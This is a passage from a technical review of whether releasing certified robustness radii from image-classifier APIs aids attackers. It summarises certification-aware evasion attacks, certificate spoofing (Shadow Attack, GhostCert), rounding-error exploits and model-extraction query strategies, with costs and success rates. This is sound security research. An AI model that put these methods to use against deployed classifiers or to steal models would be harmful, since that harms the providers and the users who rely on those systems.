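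The problem is the starting point. An attacker who already has the base classifier's weights can compute radii privately and has no reason to query anyone. Park and colleagues also trained predictors from random weights, which is closer to an outsider's position. The safety offset, which the system subtracts from every predicted share, shows how badly those predictors overestimate, because in this test the system set it at the level that a quarter of the held-out images exceeded:

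| Dataset | Offset, starting from the base classifier | Offset, starting from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (10 types of clothing) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.16 | 0.73 |

On CIFAR-100, a predictor trained from random weights overstated the vote share by about 0.73 or more on a quarter of the images, so it would be nearly useless for estimating individual radii. An outsider might do much better by starting from a public network trained on similar images, but these experiments did not include this.

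The offsets also cast doubt on how closely the predictor's reported accuracy matches that of ordinary sampling. Park and colleagues define an image as certified only if the predicted share minus the offset is above one half. At a failure probability of 1%, the CIFAR-100 offset rises to 0.76, so no image could qualify. Yet the reported certified accuracy is 33.91%, the same as with an offset of 0.16, so it seems to leave out the offset. If so, the comparison overstates the predictor's accuracy, probably most on CIFAR-100, where the offset is largest.

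Zargarbashi and colleagues' proxy certificate needs less preparation because it only predicts whether a label is safe at one fixed radius. The main version, ProxC, chooses the label by majority vote over 50 noisy copies of the input. It then makes one more noisy copy and accepts the label if that copy's score for the chosen class is above a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full certificate once on 200 to 500 unlabelled images and pick a value high enough that the proxy rarely accepts images the full certificate fails to certify.

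The guarantee is weaker than an ordinary certificate because it applies to the average over future inputs, not to any particular photograph. On average, the proxy will approve at most 5% whose prediction an attacker has changed. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, the measured error rate at a radius of 0.14 was 2.29%. At that radius, the proxy approved 56% of images, while ordinary smoothing with 2,000 copies certified 70%. These figures fell to 29% and 55% at a radius of 0.5, and to 0% and 46% at 0.75.

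Those missed approvals make the proxy poorly suited to recovering radii. At 0.75, it would return "no" for every image, including the very robust ones. An outsider would also need class scores on noisy inputs, not just labels, and between 400,000 and a million queries for full certificates on the calibration images. After that, each new image takes 51 queries and yields one yes or no. ProxC-A avoids the full certificates and needs just one query per new image, but its guarantee concerns the label of a single noisy copy, not the smoothed classifier's prediction.

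### What the provider pays

Ordinary certification takes long enough to slow an attacker down by itself. From Cohen and colleagues' timings, Park and colleagues calculate that certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs takes over 1,500 hours on a single graphics card. At that rate, one card could issue about 785 certificates a day, or one every 110 seconds. The same card could answer 7,300 queries for base-classifier labels in around 8 seconds, so a caller who recovers a withheld radius that way uses less of the provider's computing time than the certificate would have.

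Certificates that take less compute remove this limit. On CIFAR-10, RRISE saves enough compute to offset its training after about 50,000 queries when compared with sampling 10,000 copies per query, and after about 180,000 to 210,000 queries when compared with the methods that stop early. Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the number of forward passes from 2,000 to 51. They can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy does not approve an input, which brings the approval rate back up to 72% at a radius of 0.14 but takes 829 forward passes on average.

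RRISE would change how much information a radius leaks, as well as how much computation it takes. Its radius comes from a single run of a fixed network, without random votes, so the same image always gets the same radius. Sampling error normally hides the effect of changing one pixel in a large photograph, but with RRISE a caller could measure that effect directly if the API returned enough decimal places. This is an inference from the design, since Park and colleagues' experiments cover accuracy and computation, but it suggests that a provider who adopts a fast predictor should be more careful about returning its radii.

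For the cat photograph, the costs compare as follows. The last row uses the CIFAR-10 training set.

| What the API returns | Queries | Forward passes by the provider | What the caller obtains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified response | 1 | 100,000 | The radius |
| Class frequencies | 1 | 100,000 | The radius, apart from rounding |
| Yes or no at any radius the caller picks | 8 | 100,000 with a stored vote count, otherwise 800,000 | The radius to within 0.01 |
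| Base-classifier labels | 7,300 | 7,300 | An estimate of the radius and a rough direction to the boundary |
| One noisy vote per call | 7,300 | 7,300 | An estimate of the radius |
| Majority label only | About 10,000 for a ten-round search | About 1 million | An upper bound on the robust radius |
| Base-classifier labels, used to train a predictor | About 25 million, then none | About 25 million | Rough radii for any number of similar images |

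## Does a returned radius help an attacker change a prediction?

To change the cat photograph's label while altering the image as little as possible, an attacker needs a direction and a distance. The radius helps with the distance by ruling out every change smaller than 0.63, but it gives no direction. In the main experiment on attacking with certificates, the attacker had full access to the model and could compute the direction. A caller who sees only an API's answers is in a much weaker position, so the results don't carry over directly.

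### The Certification Aware Attack

Cullen and colleagues presented the Certification Aware Attack at the ICML machine learning conference in 2024. They designed it for an attacker who can compute gradients and certificates at any input. The attacker searches outwards from the original image until the label changes, then moves back towards the original.

While the label is still "cat", the attacker computes which small change to the input would most quickly close the gap between the top two classes' vote shares, and moves in that direction. A step shorter than the certified radius cannot change the label, so the attacker goes 1% to 10% further than the radius. If certified balls from earlier steps also cover the path ahead, the attacker skips past those too.

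Once the label changes, say to "dog", the new image has its own certified radius, and every image within that radius is also labelled "dog". The attacker can therefore move back towards the original photograph by slightly less than the new radius and be sure to keep the wrong label. Repeating this makes the change smaller and harder to notice.

If the boundary is flat and the radii are exact, the attacker needs only two moves. With a radius of 0.63 and a margin of 5%, the first step is 0.66 long and ends 0.03 beyond the boundary, at a "dog" image with a radius of 0.03. The attacker then moves back by 95% of that radius, and the final image is 0.632 from the original. If the boundary is curved, the first step might lead to another "cat" image with a radius of 0.40, and the next step would then be 0.42.

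The moves back are usually short. A radius can change by no more than the distance moved, so a step that ends 0.03 outside a certified ball cannot reach a "dog" image with a radius above 0.03.

The attack also has a minimum and a maximum step. The minimum is for images where the vote is too close to certify anything. If the maximum is shorter than the radius, the attacker stays inside the ball and the certificate has no effect on that step. Cullen and colleagues count an adversarial example as a success only if its own radius is non-zero, because they expect a radius of zero would prompt somebody to inspect the image.

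Vote counts don't have useful gradients, because a tiny change to the image usually changes no votes. Cullen and colleagues therefore used a smooth approximation, called a Gumbel softmax, in place of the step that picks a class for each noisy copy of the image. An attacker can do this only with access to the model's internals.

### Smaller changes, found faster

They tested the attack on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using smoothed ResNet-18 networks at σ = 0.5 and 1.0. They compared it with four existing attacks, all aimed at the smoothed classifier. The strongest of these was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a step of fixed length along the gradient. The others were Carlini-Wagner, AutoAttack and DeepFool.

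PGD, Carlini-Wagner and the new attack were each run with many settings. The setting chosen for each attack was the one that made the smallest changes among those that succeeded on over 90% of images. If none reached 90%, the setting with the highest success rate was chosen. In the table, "smallest change" is the share of successfully attacked images on which the new attack made a smaller change than every other attack.

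| Dataset | σ | Success rate (new attack / PGD) | Smallest change | Median change (new attack / PGD) | Median seconds (new attack / PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% / 91% | 73% | 2.02 / 2.17 | 0.34 / 2.04 |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 97% / 99% | 97% | 2.23 / 2.62 | 1.22 / 2.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% / 92% | 87% | 0.83 / 0.92 | 0.53 / 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% / 99% | 92% | 1.26 / 1.46 | 0.86 / 2.15 |
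| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% / 82% | 84% | 1.14 / 2.05 | 4.49 / 51.46 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% / 91% | 63% | 1.43 / 3.42 | 5.21 / 50.49 |

The CIFAR-10 results are the most convincing. At σ = 0.5, the new attack and PGD succeeded about equally often, but the new attack's median change to the image was about 10% smaller and took a quarter of the time to find. The other three attacks did far worse, with median changes between 2.44 and 4.00. However, Cullen and colleagues did not tune AutoAttack or DeepFool in the same way, so PGD is the more informative comparison.

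### Weaker results on ImageNet and other models

On ImageNet, the medians are hard to compare because the new attack failed much more often than PGD. Each median covers only the images on which that attack succeeded, and the failures were probably the harder images. At σ = 1.0, the new attack changed the label on 52% of images with a median perturbation of 1.43, so it changed the label on about 26% of all images with a perturbation of 1.43 or less. PGD changed the label on about 46% with a perturbation of 3.42 or less. These figures don't show which attack would do better on the same images.

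A separate comparison at matched success rates does favour the new attack. Measured as a percentage above the certified radius, its changes on ImageNet were more than 30 percentage points smaller than those of PGD and Carlini-Wagner. But the computation was so slow that Cullen and colleagues chose settings for those two attacks using only 50 ImageNet images instead of the 500 they had aimed for. They think a wider range of settings, especially for the maximum step, might raise their attack's success rate. The share of ImageNet images on which the new attack made the smallest change at σ = 1.0 is 54% in the paper's text but 63% in its table.

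They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with MACER, a method meant to enlarge certified radii. At σ = 0.25, the new attack and PGD both succeeded on every image, but the new attack's median change was smaller (0.83 against 1.03). Its success rate fell to 77% at σ = 0.5 and 59% at σ = 1.0, while PGD stayed at 95% or above and DeepFool at 100%. At both of these noise levels, the new attack's median change was still smaller than PGD's, but larger relative to the certified radius.

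The certified radii of the MACER models were oddly small. At σ = 0.25, the typical successful change was about 24 times the radius, which implies radii of around 0.03. The minimum step in the main experiments was between 0.004 and 0.039, so with similar settings the minimum, not the certificate, would often have determined the step length.

The only test without smoothing used interval bound propagation, a simple bound propagation method, on a small MNIST network with two convolutional and two linear layers. The new attack again did better than PGD, the only other attack tested, but Cullen and colleagues had not fully explored the settings of either attack. They argue that this risk should be assessed for every certification method, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one small network.

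### Was the certificate responsible?

Unlike PGD, the new attack reduces the gap between two vote shares. It also varies its step length and moves back after finding a wrong label, whereas the paper describes PGD as using a fixed step and not moving back.

After finding an adversarial example at a distance of 1.0, an attacker can bisect back towards the original input without certificates, using seven labels to locate the change in prediction to within 0.01. The paper does not report a comparison between the new attack and a version that uses fixed steps and bisection, which would have been a better test of the certificate's value.

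The test with a guessed sigma also suggests that the attacker may not need the exact guarantee, only a step of roughly the right size. Cullen and colleagues gave the attacker the class frequencies but not the true sigma of 1.0. Results remained similar with approximate values, and in some settings a 50% overestimate made the changes smaller. That overestimate makes every calculated radius 50% too long, so the radii no longer guarantee anything.

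The result is hard to apply to APIs mainly because the attacker didn't need anyone to return a certificate. Anyone with the model can calculate the radius themselves, using far fewer copies than a provider would. The complete attack on an ImageNet photograph, including the certificates, took about 4.5 seconds on two graphics cards, whereas Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to compute one certificate from 100,000 copies. Newer cards and a smaller network explain part of the difference, but the attacker probably also used much rougher certificates.

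*Et Tu Certifications* concludes that providers should keep certificates confidential. Its experiment supports the narrower claim that certificates can help an attacker who already has gradients. It doesn't measure how much a returned radius would help a caller who has no gradients and can't compute the radius independently.

### Finding a direction from radii alone

The simplest way to estimate a gradient is by finite differences. The caller changes one input value slightly, measures how much the radius changes, and repeats this for every value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so this takes 3,073 certified responses, including one for the unaltered image. At 100,000 noisy copies per response, the provider runs about 307 million forward passes for a single gradient.

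The measurements are also noisy. At σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 0.9, the difference between two radii has a sampling error of about 0.0038. The radius changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, and that slope is spread over 3,072 input values, so the slope for a typical value is at most 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. Changing one value by 0.2, a fifth of its full range, therefore typically moves the radius by at most 0.0036, which is about the size of the sampling error.

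The caller can still get a useful direction by combining all 3,072 measurements. If the boundary is flat, the estimated direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.7 with the true one. Measuring the starting radius ten times instead of once would raise this to nearly 0.8, because an error in that radius affects every difference.

Changing all the values at once is more efficient. A random pattern of length 1.0 shifts each value by about 5 brightness steps out of 255 and typically changes the radius by 0.018, nearly five times the sampling error. About 1,500 such patterns, at right angles to one another, would give a cosine of 0.7.

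Greater precision would hardly improve on that. Each pattern measures the slope in only one direction, so n perfect measurements give a cosine of about √(n/3,072) unless the caller already has some idea of which directions are steep. With 100 measurements, the cosine is 0.18. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so even 1,500 perfect measurements would give only 0.1.

If the API also returns the base classifier's labels, the caller can estimate the gradient without radii by averaging the noise added to labelled copies of the input. The table compares the three methods for estimating one gradient on CIFAR-10, assuming a flat boundary. Its values are calculated, not measured in experiments.

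| Method | Queries | Forward passes | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radii, changing one value at a time | 3,073 | 307 million | 0.7 |
| Radii, changing all values at once | 1,500 | 150 million | 0.7 |
| Base-classifier labels on noisy copies | 7,300 | 7,300 | 0.67 |

Using radii instead of labels reduces the number of queries by a factor of about five but increases the provider's computation about 20,000-fold. An attack that needs ten gradients would need ten times as many queries and ten times as much computation. Labels are much more attractive to an attacker if the provider charges for computation or takes minutes to certify an image.

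The one-pass predictor that Park and colleagues propose could reverse this, because 3,073 radii without sampling error would take only 3,073 forward passes. But the caller would obtain the predictor's gradient, and how well that would guide an attack on the smoothed classifier depends on how closely the predictor and the classifier agree away from ordinary images.

A returned radius also helps an attacker more if the API otherwise returns only majority labels. Far from the boundary, a small change to the input changes the radius but not the label. Near the boundary, a majority vote over 100 copies has a sampling error equivalent to a distance of about 0.06, compared with 0.003 for a certified radius. An attacker who relies on labels therefore has to make much larger changes to get a reliable answer, and large changes are less informative when the boundary is curved.

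### Cheaper ways to use a radius

An attacker can get a direction from another source and use the radius only to check it. For example, the attacker could train a substitute model on similar photographs, compute its gradient, move the cat photograph by 0.1 in that direction and ask for a new radius. If the radius falls from 0.63 to 0.55, the fall is 80% of the largest possible for a move of that size, give or take about 4 percentage points. If the radius hardly changes, the attacker can discard the direction after one query. With labels alone, the attacker would have to follow each direction until the label changed and then bisect, which takes around eight queries.

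This would be the closest API version of the Certification Aware Attack. The attacker would use the substitute to choose the direction of each step and the returned radius to set its length. Each step would take one certified response instead of thousands. The attack's success would depend on how well the substitute's gradients matched the real model's, and Cullen and colleagues did not test it.

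An attacker can also use radii to choose a target. A fraudster with 1,000 photographs who needs any one of them misclassified could request a radius for each and start with the smallest. The ranking would be imperfect because the certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. In Cullen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the gap between the certified radius and the nearest adversarial example they found was larger, in percentage terms, for images with lower vote shares. Some images with small radii will therefore be harder to attack than their radii suggest.

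Qu, Li and Wang (2023), in *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models*, tested a similar idea within single images. A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, such as "road" or "pedestrian", and the attacker tries to change as many of those classes as possible. The attacker computes a certified radius for each pixel by smoothing, then gives pixels with small radii more weight when choosing how to alter the image. An attacker with full access to the model reduced the share of correctly labelled pixels by up to 50% more, in relative terms, than plain PGD did.

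They also built a version for an attacker who can query the model for confidence scores but not gradients. It estimates the gradient from two queries per round, and they report that adding the radii made it more effective. This is closer to an API attack than the experiment by Cullen and colleagues, but the attacker still computes the radii from the model's answers. If the API returned a radius for every pixel, the attacker would not need the queries used to compute them. They did not test whether returned radii would help an attacker who lacks the scores.

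*Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (2023) applies the same weighting to graph neural networks, which classify items, such as people in a social network, by their connections. The weighting made existing attacks substantially stronger, including some that tamper with the training data. In both studies, the radius helps the attacker decide where to concentrate a limited change, which may be more practical than using it to estimate gradients.

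### Getting a large radius for a wrong answer

Some attackers also want the wrong answer to look trustworthy. If a hospital sends scans with small radii to a second reader, an attacker who wants to avoid that reader needs a wrong label and a large radius. The Shadow Attack is designed to produce both. Ghiasi and colleagues used it to make a classifier label an image of a black swan as a hook and certify that label.

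The attacker chooses a wrong class and changes the image so that as many noisy copies as possible receive that label. For smoothed classifiers, the attack averaged the loss over 400 noisy copies and ran for 300 rounds of optimization. Penalties for uneven changes and colour shifts keep the image looking natural, but there is no fixed limit on its total distance from the original image.

The attack found an adversarial example for every image on which the classifier gave an answer. A stricter version that could only lighten or darken pixels succeeded 98.5% of the time. On ImageNet, the spoofed radii were mostly smaller than the natural ones, so an attacker would find it harder to pass a strict radius threshold there than on CIFAR-10.

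The attack also worked against bound propagation. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, which certifies that no change of up to a set amount per pixel will alter the label. With a limit of 2 brightness steps, their results table implies that 46% to 50% of attacked images received a certificate for a wrong label, depending on network size, while 42% to 46% of untouched images received one for the right label. The paper's text gives roughly 15% for the attacked images, which doesn't match the table. With a limit of 8 steps, the table implies about 33% for attacked images and 28% to 29% for untouched ones.

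When the attackers in that test optimized only for a wrong label, without targeting the certificate, the share of failures was about 50% higher on average because those images tended to receive weaker certificates.

The Shadow Attack makes large changes to an image. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, AAAI 2026) introduces GhostCert, an attack designed to make smaller ones. GhostCert divides the image into natural regions, such as a dog's head or a patch of grass, and changes only those that most influence the classifier. In one example, the original image had a radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack needed a change of 13.28 to get a wrong label with a radius of 1.14, while GhostCert needed a change of 4 and got a radius of 1.23.

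Both changes are far larger than 0.40, so neither contradicts the original certificate. But people can miss changes this large when the changes follow the shapes in the picture. In a user study, participants judged the GhostCert image the more natural of the two in 58% to 74% of comparisons, depending on the size of the change.

Vo and colleagues tested attacks on 100 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each combination of model and noise level. Against an ensemble of three smoothed networks at σ = 0.25, GhostCert caused a wrong label on nearly every photograph, compared with about 40% for the Shadow Attack. When the attacker had to produce one particular wrong class, GhostCert succeeded on over 80% and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%. Success rates in this harder test were lower at σ = 0.5 and 1.0. The most resistant defence they tried was DensePure, which uses a diffusion model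 to remove noise from each copy before classifying it. GhostCert still succeeded against it on between 30% and 100% of photographs at σ = 0.25, depending on how large a change they allowed.

Failed attempts could still help an attacker who wants to stop the system from answering. With changes limited to 2, a single network at σ = 0.5 abstained on 84% of the photographs that GhostCert tried to move into a chosen class.

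Both attacks require the model's weights and the noise level. They optimize how consistently the model assigns the wrong label to noisy copies, so the attacker doesn't need the API to return a radius. A returned radius would help a caller without the weights much more. After reaching a wrong label, that caller could try small changes to the image and keep the ones that increased the radius. With labels alone, the caller couldn't distinguish a barely certified "dog" from one with a radius of 1.5, and so couldn't tell whether the image would pass the hospital's threshold. The published tests don't cover using the radius this way.

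An attacker could also interfere with the noise. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson consider attacks on smoothing through the random number generator. These would require access to the provider's software or suppliers, not just its API.

### Exploiting rounding errors

The rounding errors that Jin and colleagues exploited can leave an adversarial example just inside the reported radius. For a linear classifier, the attacker asks for the radius and moves the image exactly that far toward the decision boundary. The attacker then tries thousands of nearly identical images, each with some values shifted to a neighbouring floating-point number. If rounding has made the reported radius slightly too large, one of these images may get a different label while its measured distance from the original is still within the radius.

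In one example, with pixel values from 0 to 255, an image of a "1" had a reported radius of 333.6087764918925. An altered image at a measured distance of 333.6087764918924, just inside that radius, got the label "0". This disproved the guarantee, although the attacker gained almost nothing in distance.

The success rates depend heavily on how the attacker measures distance. With ordinary computer arithmetic, the attack worked on about half of randomly generated linear classifiers and on up to 23% of images for linear classifiers trained on MNIST digits. With a stricter method that also accounts for rounding in the distance, the rates fell to about 5% for the random classifiers and at most 0.16% for the MNIST ones, and these remaining successes clearly violate the guarantee.

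For neural networks, Jin and colleagues reversed the order by finding an adversarial example first and then using a verification tool to check whether the image was safe at that distance. One tool wrongly approved 53 of 2,078 examples on a very small network, and another wrongly approved 1,531 of 9,671 on a normally trained network with 100 hidden nodes. An API that returns only yes or no for a distance the caller chooses would let an attacker run the same check.

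They also report success rates of up to 21% against randomized smoothing, but rounding may not be the main cause. That result came from votes over 100 noisy copies, with 1,000 candidate images for each original. If the correct class has a true vote share of 60% at the edge of the ball, a vote over 100 copies will pick the wrong class about 2% of the time. At least one of 1,000 such candidates will then almost certainly be misclassified. With 10,000 copies, the highest success rate fell to under 5%, and at σ = 1.0 the attack worked on one of 2,115 images. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how the attack's success relates to the failure probability that smoothing already allows.

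The attacker needs the model's weights to know which way to move, but returned radii could supply that direction if the classifier is linear and the certificate is exact. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 785 radii with enough decimal places would reveal the direction of the boundary, and the last decimal places of another radius would give the distance to aim for. Jin and colleagues did not test an attacker without the weights. Their proposed fix computes a range certain to contain the true radius and returns its lower end. It reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero.

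## Does a returned radius make the model easier to copy?

A returned radius probably makes the model somewhat easier to copy, but no published experiment appears to have measured by how much. Measuring this would require training one copy on the model's labels and another on its labels and certified radii, then comparing the two. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on models that returned class probabilities, counterfactuals or gradients, and from the mathematics of simple classifiers.

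Park and colleagues unintentionally came close to testing model copying, because the predictors they trained from random weights were in effect copies built from vote shares. Those predictors did badly on datasets with many classes, but this is weak evidence about copying because the tests measured how well the predictors certified images, not how often they chose the same class as the original model.

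How useful a radius is to an attacker also depends on what the copy is for. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) distinguishes theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a copy that is accurate enough on the task to replace a paid API. Someone doing reconnaissance is preparing another attack, such as a search for adversarial examples, and wants fidelity, because the copy has to make the same mistakes as the original. In the extreme case, called functionally equivalent extraction, the copy agrees with the original on every possible input. Radii give information about where the class boundaries are, so they should help more with fidelity than with accuracy.

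### Five outputs and one linear classifier

Suppose an API serves a two-class linear classifier for 784-pixel images, the size of MNIST digits. The number of queries needed to recover the classifier's boundary depends heavily on what the API returns. The query counts for labels and radii are calculated, not measured.

| Output returned with each query | Queries to recover the boundary |
|---|---|
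| Label | About 16,000 |
| Exact radius | 785 |
| Class probabilities | 785 |
| Counterfactual (nearest by L2 distance) | 1 |
| Score and gradient | 1 |

With labels alone, the caller can look for 784 points on the boundary. Bisecting between two images, one from each class, locates each point to within a millionth of the distance between the images in 20 queries. With exact radii, the caller needs one more query than there are pixels, as in the earlier example with three inputs.

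Copying a model from class probabilities takes the same number of queries and works in a similar way. Logistic regression, a common linear classifier, converts the total w·x + b into a probability. The caller reverses the conversion, gets one linear equation per query, and solves for the 784 weights and the constant. Tramèr and colleagues introduced this attack in 2016, and *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that they demonstrated their extraction attacks on the BigML and Amazon prediction services.

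Radii and class probabilities are equivalent only when there are two classes. With ten classes, each set of probabilities gives nine equations, so 785 queries are still enough. Each radius gives only one equation, about the nearest boundary, so a caller would need at least 7,000 radii to solve for the classifier's roughly 7,000 unknowns. An exact radius therefore reveals more than a label but less than the class probabilities. A sampled radius reveals less than an exact one because it has random error and a cap.

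### A distance without a location

A counterfactual reveals much more than a radius because it includes a location. Suppose the boundary is 2x₁ − x₂ = 3 and the input is (3, 0). The nearest boundary point by L2 distance is (1.8, 0.6), which is 1.34 away. An exact radius would give the caller only that distance, and every line tangent to the circle of that radius around the input would fit it. The counterfactual also gives the caller the point (1.8, 0.6), which leaves only one of those lines. The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the boundary is the line through (1.8, 0.6) perpendicular to the path from (3, 0).

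*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that this works for linear models with any number of inputs if the distance measure is differentiable (has no corners), as L2 distance is. The caller also needs one label to know which class is on each side of the boundary.

The result changes if the provider measures distance by the largest change to any single input value. For the same input, the nearest boundary point is now (2, 1), because the shortest way to reach the boundary is to change both values by the same amount. The caller learns whether each value should go up or down but not how much weight the model gives it. The line x₁ − x₂ = 1 would have produced the same counterfactual. A second query, at (−1, 1), separates the two candidates, since the true boundary returns (1, −1) and the other line would return (0.5, −0.5). In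 general, Otto and colleagues need p + 1 counterfactuals for a model with p inputs when the distance measure has corners. Exact L2 radii require the same number, so returning the location saves the caller no queries in this case.

They also consider robust counterfactuals, which lie far enough past the boundary that small changes don't undo them, and conclude that these double the number of queries. But the additional queries are requests for labels, which the caller needs to tell which side of the returned point the boundary is on. An API that returns a label with each counterfactual would make them unnecessary. With L2 distance there is no real difference anyway, since both attacks take one counterfactual and one label.

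Part of their analysis also applies to radii. They ask what a caller can deduce from a fixed collection of old answers, without choosing new inputs. Each counterfactual implies a ball around its input in which every point has the same label, and a certified radius gives the caller the same kind of ball. To classify a new point, the caller considers every flat boundary that keeps each ball entirely on the side matching its label. If all of those boundaries put the point on the "yes" side, the caller knows its label without querying it. Larger radii leave fewer possible boundaries, whereas labels alone rule out only those that misclassify the inputs themselves. This extends their result to certified radii, which they did not study, and it depends on the caller knowing that the model is linear.

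### Decision trees

Decision trees classify by a series of yes-or-no tests such as "income above 30,000?", so their boundaries run parallel to the axes. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, recover them exactly from counterfactuals:

1. Start with the whole input space as a single box and query its centre.
2. Ask for the nearest counterfactual inside the box. Whichever input value has changed reveals one of the tree's tests.
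3. Cut the box in two at that value and repeat the procedure in each part.
4. When a box contains no counterfactual, give all of it the label of its centre.

In the paper's example, the input space is a square with sides of length 1. The centre, (0.5, 0.5), has the counterfactual (0.5, 0.4), so the tree must have a test at x₂ = 0.4. On tables of data about income, credit and criminal justice, the method recovered trees with complete fidelity. It needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an attack by Tramèr and colleagues that needs the API to reveal which leaf each input reaches. The method also works on random forests, which combine many trees.

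The attack requires an API that lets the caller confine the search to a chosen box and returns either the true nearest counterfactual or a reliable answer that there isn't one. This is more than APIs usually offer.

Exact radii could replace some of those answers. The radius at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.1, but this doesn't show which direction the nearest boundary is in. The caller can then query (0.51, 0.52), which moves each value by a different amount. If the radius rises by 0.02, the nearest boundary is at a lower x₂, because only x₂ moved by 0.02. Two radii then give the same information as one counterfactual, as long as the inputs are continuous and the nearest boundary point is not at a corner.

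Radii do badly at step 4 because a ball fills only part of a box, and that part shrinks as the number of inputs grows. The largest ball inside a cube fills 79% of it with two inputs, 16% with five and 0.004% with fourteen. A caller would need a great many radii to confirm that a box has one label throughout, whereas the counterfactual attack confirms it in one query.

### What extra outputs did for copies of larger models

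*SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, which are outputs that show why a model gave its answer. Half of the studies concern copying a model. None of the explanations is a certified radius, but the results give a sense of how much an additional output can help an attacker.

Gradients reduce the number of queries needed to copy a model the most. In an experiment by Milli and colleagues, a copy of a small MNIST network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. For two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries roughly tenfold. An attacker who assembled ten MNIST gradients from radii, one pixel at a time, would need 7,850 certified responses, nearly eight times as many queries as using labels.

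MEGEX, an attack by Miura and colleagues, copies a CIFAR-10 model without any real images. Using gradients, it reached 81.13% accuracy after 2.5 million queries, while an older attack that used only probabilities needed 20 million for the same accuracy. This comparison may overstate the benefit of gradients, because it relies on Miura and colleagues' reproduction of the older attack. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) lists the older attack at 88.10% accuracy with 20 million queries.

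For counterfactuals, Oksuz and colleagues cite work by Aïvodji and colleagues on Adult, a set of census records used to predict whether a person's income is high or low. An attacker who knew only how each input value was distributed, not how the values were related, built a copy with about 93% fidelity using 1,000 queries. About three quarters of the people in Adult have low incomes, so a copy that always predicted low income would already agree with an accurate model on most records. A more informative result is that an attack using counterfactuals, with no knowledge of the data, beat a conventional attack that had eight times as many labels and full knowledge of the distribution.

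Each counterfactual also gives the copy a new labelled training example just across the boundary, which a radius doesn't. Returning several varied counterfactuals helps further. Khouna and colleagues found that the attack of Aïvodji and colleagues, and a later refinement of it, produced better copies from approximate counterfactuals than from the nearest ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied.

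The closest parallel to adding a radius is an experiment by Yan and colleagues, who trained copies to match both the original model's predictions and its feature-importance maps, which show how much each part of the image mattered. Adding the maps raised accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST, 1.53 on FashionMNIST, 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100. Oksuz and colleagues consider this one of the cleaner comparisons, because most of the other studies also changed the attack in other ways. A map contains a number for every region or pixel, so a single radius would probably add less.

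### Copying from labels alone

Returning only the label does not prevent copying. Sanyal and colleagues copied CIFAR-10 classifiers from labels without using any of the training images. Their attack trains a generator, a network that produces artificial images. The original classifier labels these images, and the copy learns from those labels. The generator needs gradients to improve, but the original's are unavailable, so it uses those of the half-trained copy. Adding a penalty that pushes the generator to produce images of every class raised the copy's accuracy by about 6 points in one test.

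They also ran the attack with probabilities in place of labels. The original was 95.59% accurate.

| Images used to guide the generator | Copy's accuracy from labels | Copy's accuracy from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Random shapes in greyscale | 84.51% | 91.24% |
| Photographs from 10 unrelated classes | 85.53% | 90.88% |
| Photographs from 40 unrelated classes | 92.06% | 93.96% |

Copies trained on probabilities were 5 to 7 points more accurate than copies trained on labels when the attacker had poor images, and about 2 points more accurate when the attacker had better images. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the copies trained on labels had 8 million queries and the others had 20 million. In a separate test with smaller networks, though, accuracy from labels had stopped improving by 8 million queries, so the larger budget may not explain much of the gap.

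Improvements in label-only attacks have made a more striking difference than the type of output the API returns. An earlier label-only attack used 4 billion queries and produced a copy with 50.18% accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues reached 85.92% against a similar model with 8 million queries, a five-hundredfold reduction that did not depend on any change to the API. A provider who withholds radii to make copying harder could lose that protection when attack methods next improve.

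An attacker who already has suitable images gains even less from additional outputs. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) gave attackers part of the original model's CIFAR-10 training images and trained copies on the original's probabilities, its predicted labels, or the dataset's true labels. All three copies were about equally accurate and learned at about the same speed. With half of the images, the copy trained on probabilities was 92.09% accurate, compared with 95.54% for the original. Probabilities helped only attackers who had few suitable images and used very different ones for the rest of their queries.

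In that setting, a radius probably wouldn't help someone copy the model. A smoothed model's class frequencies determine its radius, so the radius can't provide more information than the frequencies do. This inference isn't certain because Shafran and colleagues used ordinary class probabilities, which describe the model at one input, while vote frequencies also describe the surrounding area. They also measured only accuracy, leaving out fidelity because the attacks designed for it, including one by Carlini and colleagues that uses ideas from code-breaking, require far more queries.

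The result may be different for fidelity. Once a copy agrees with the original on 90% of inputs, the attacker can predict most labels in advance, and on CIFAR-10 a label then carries less than one bit of information on average. The radius is harder to predict. If the copy gives "cat" a 0.99 vote share and the returned radius implies 0.6, the attacker has found an error in the copy's boundary that they could not have detected from the label alone.

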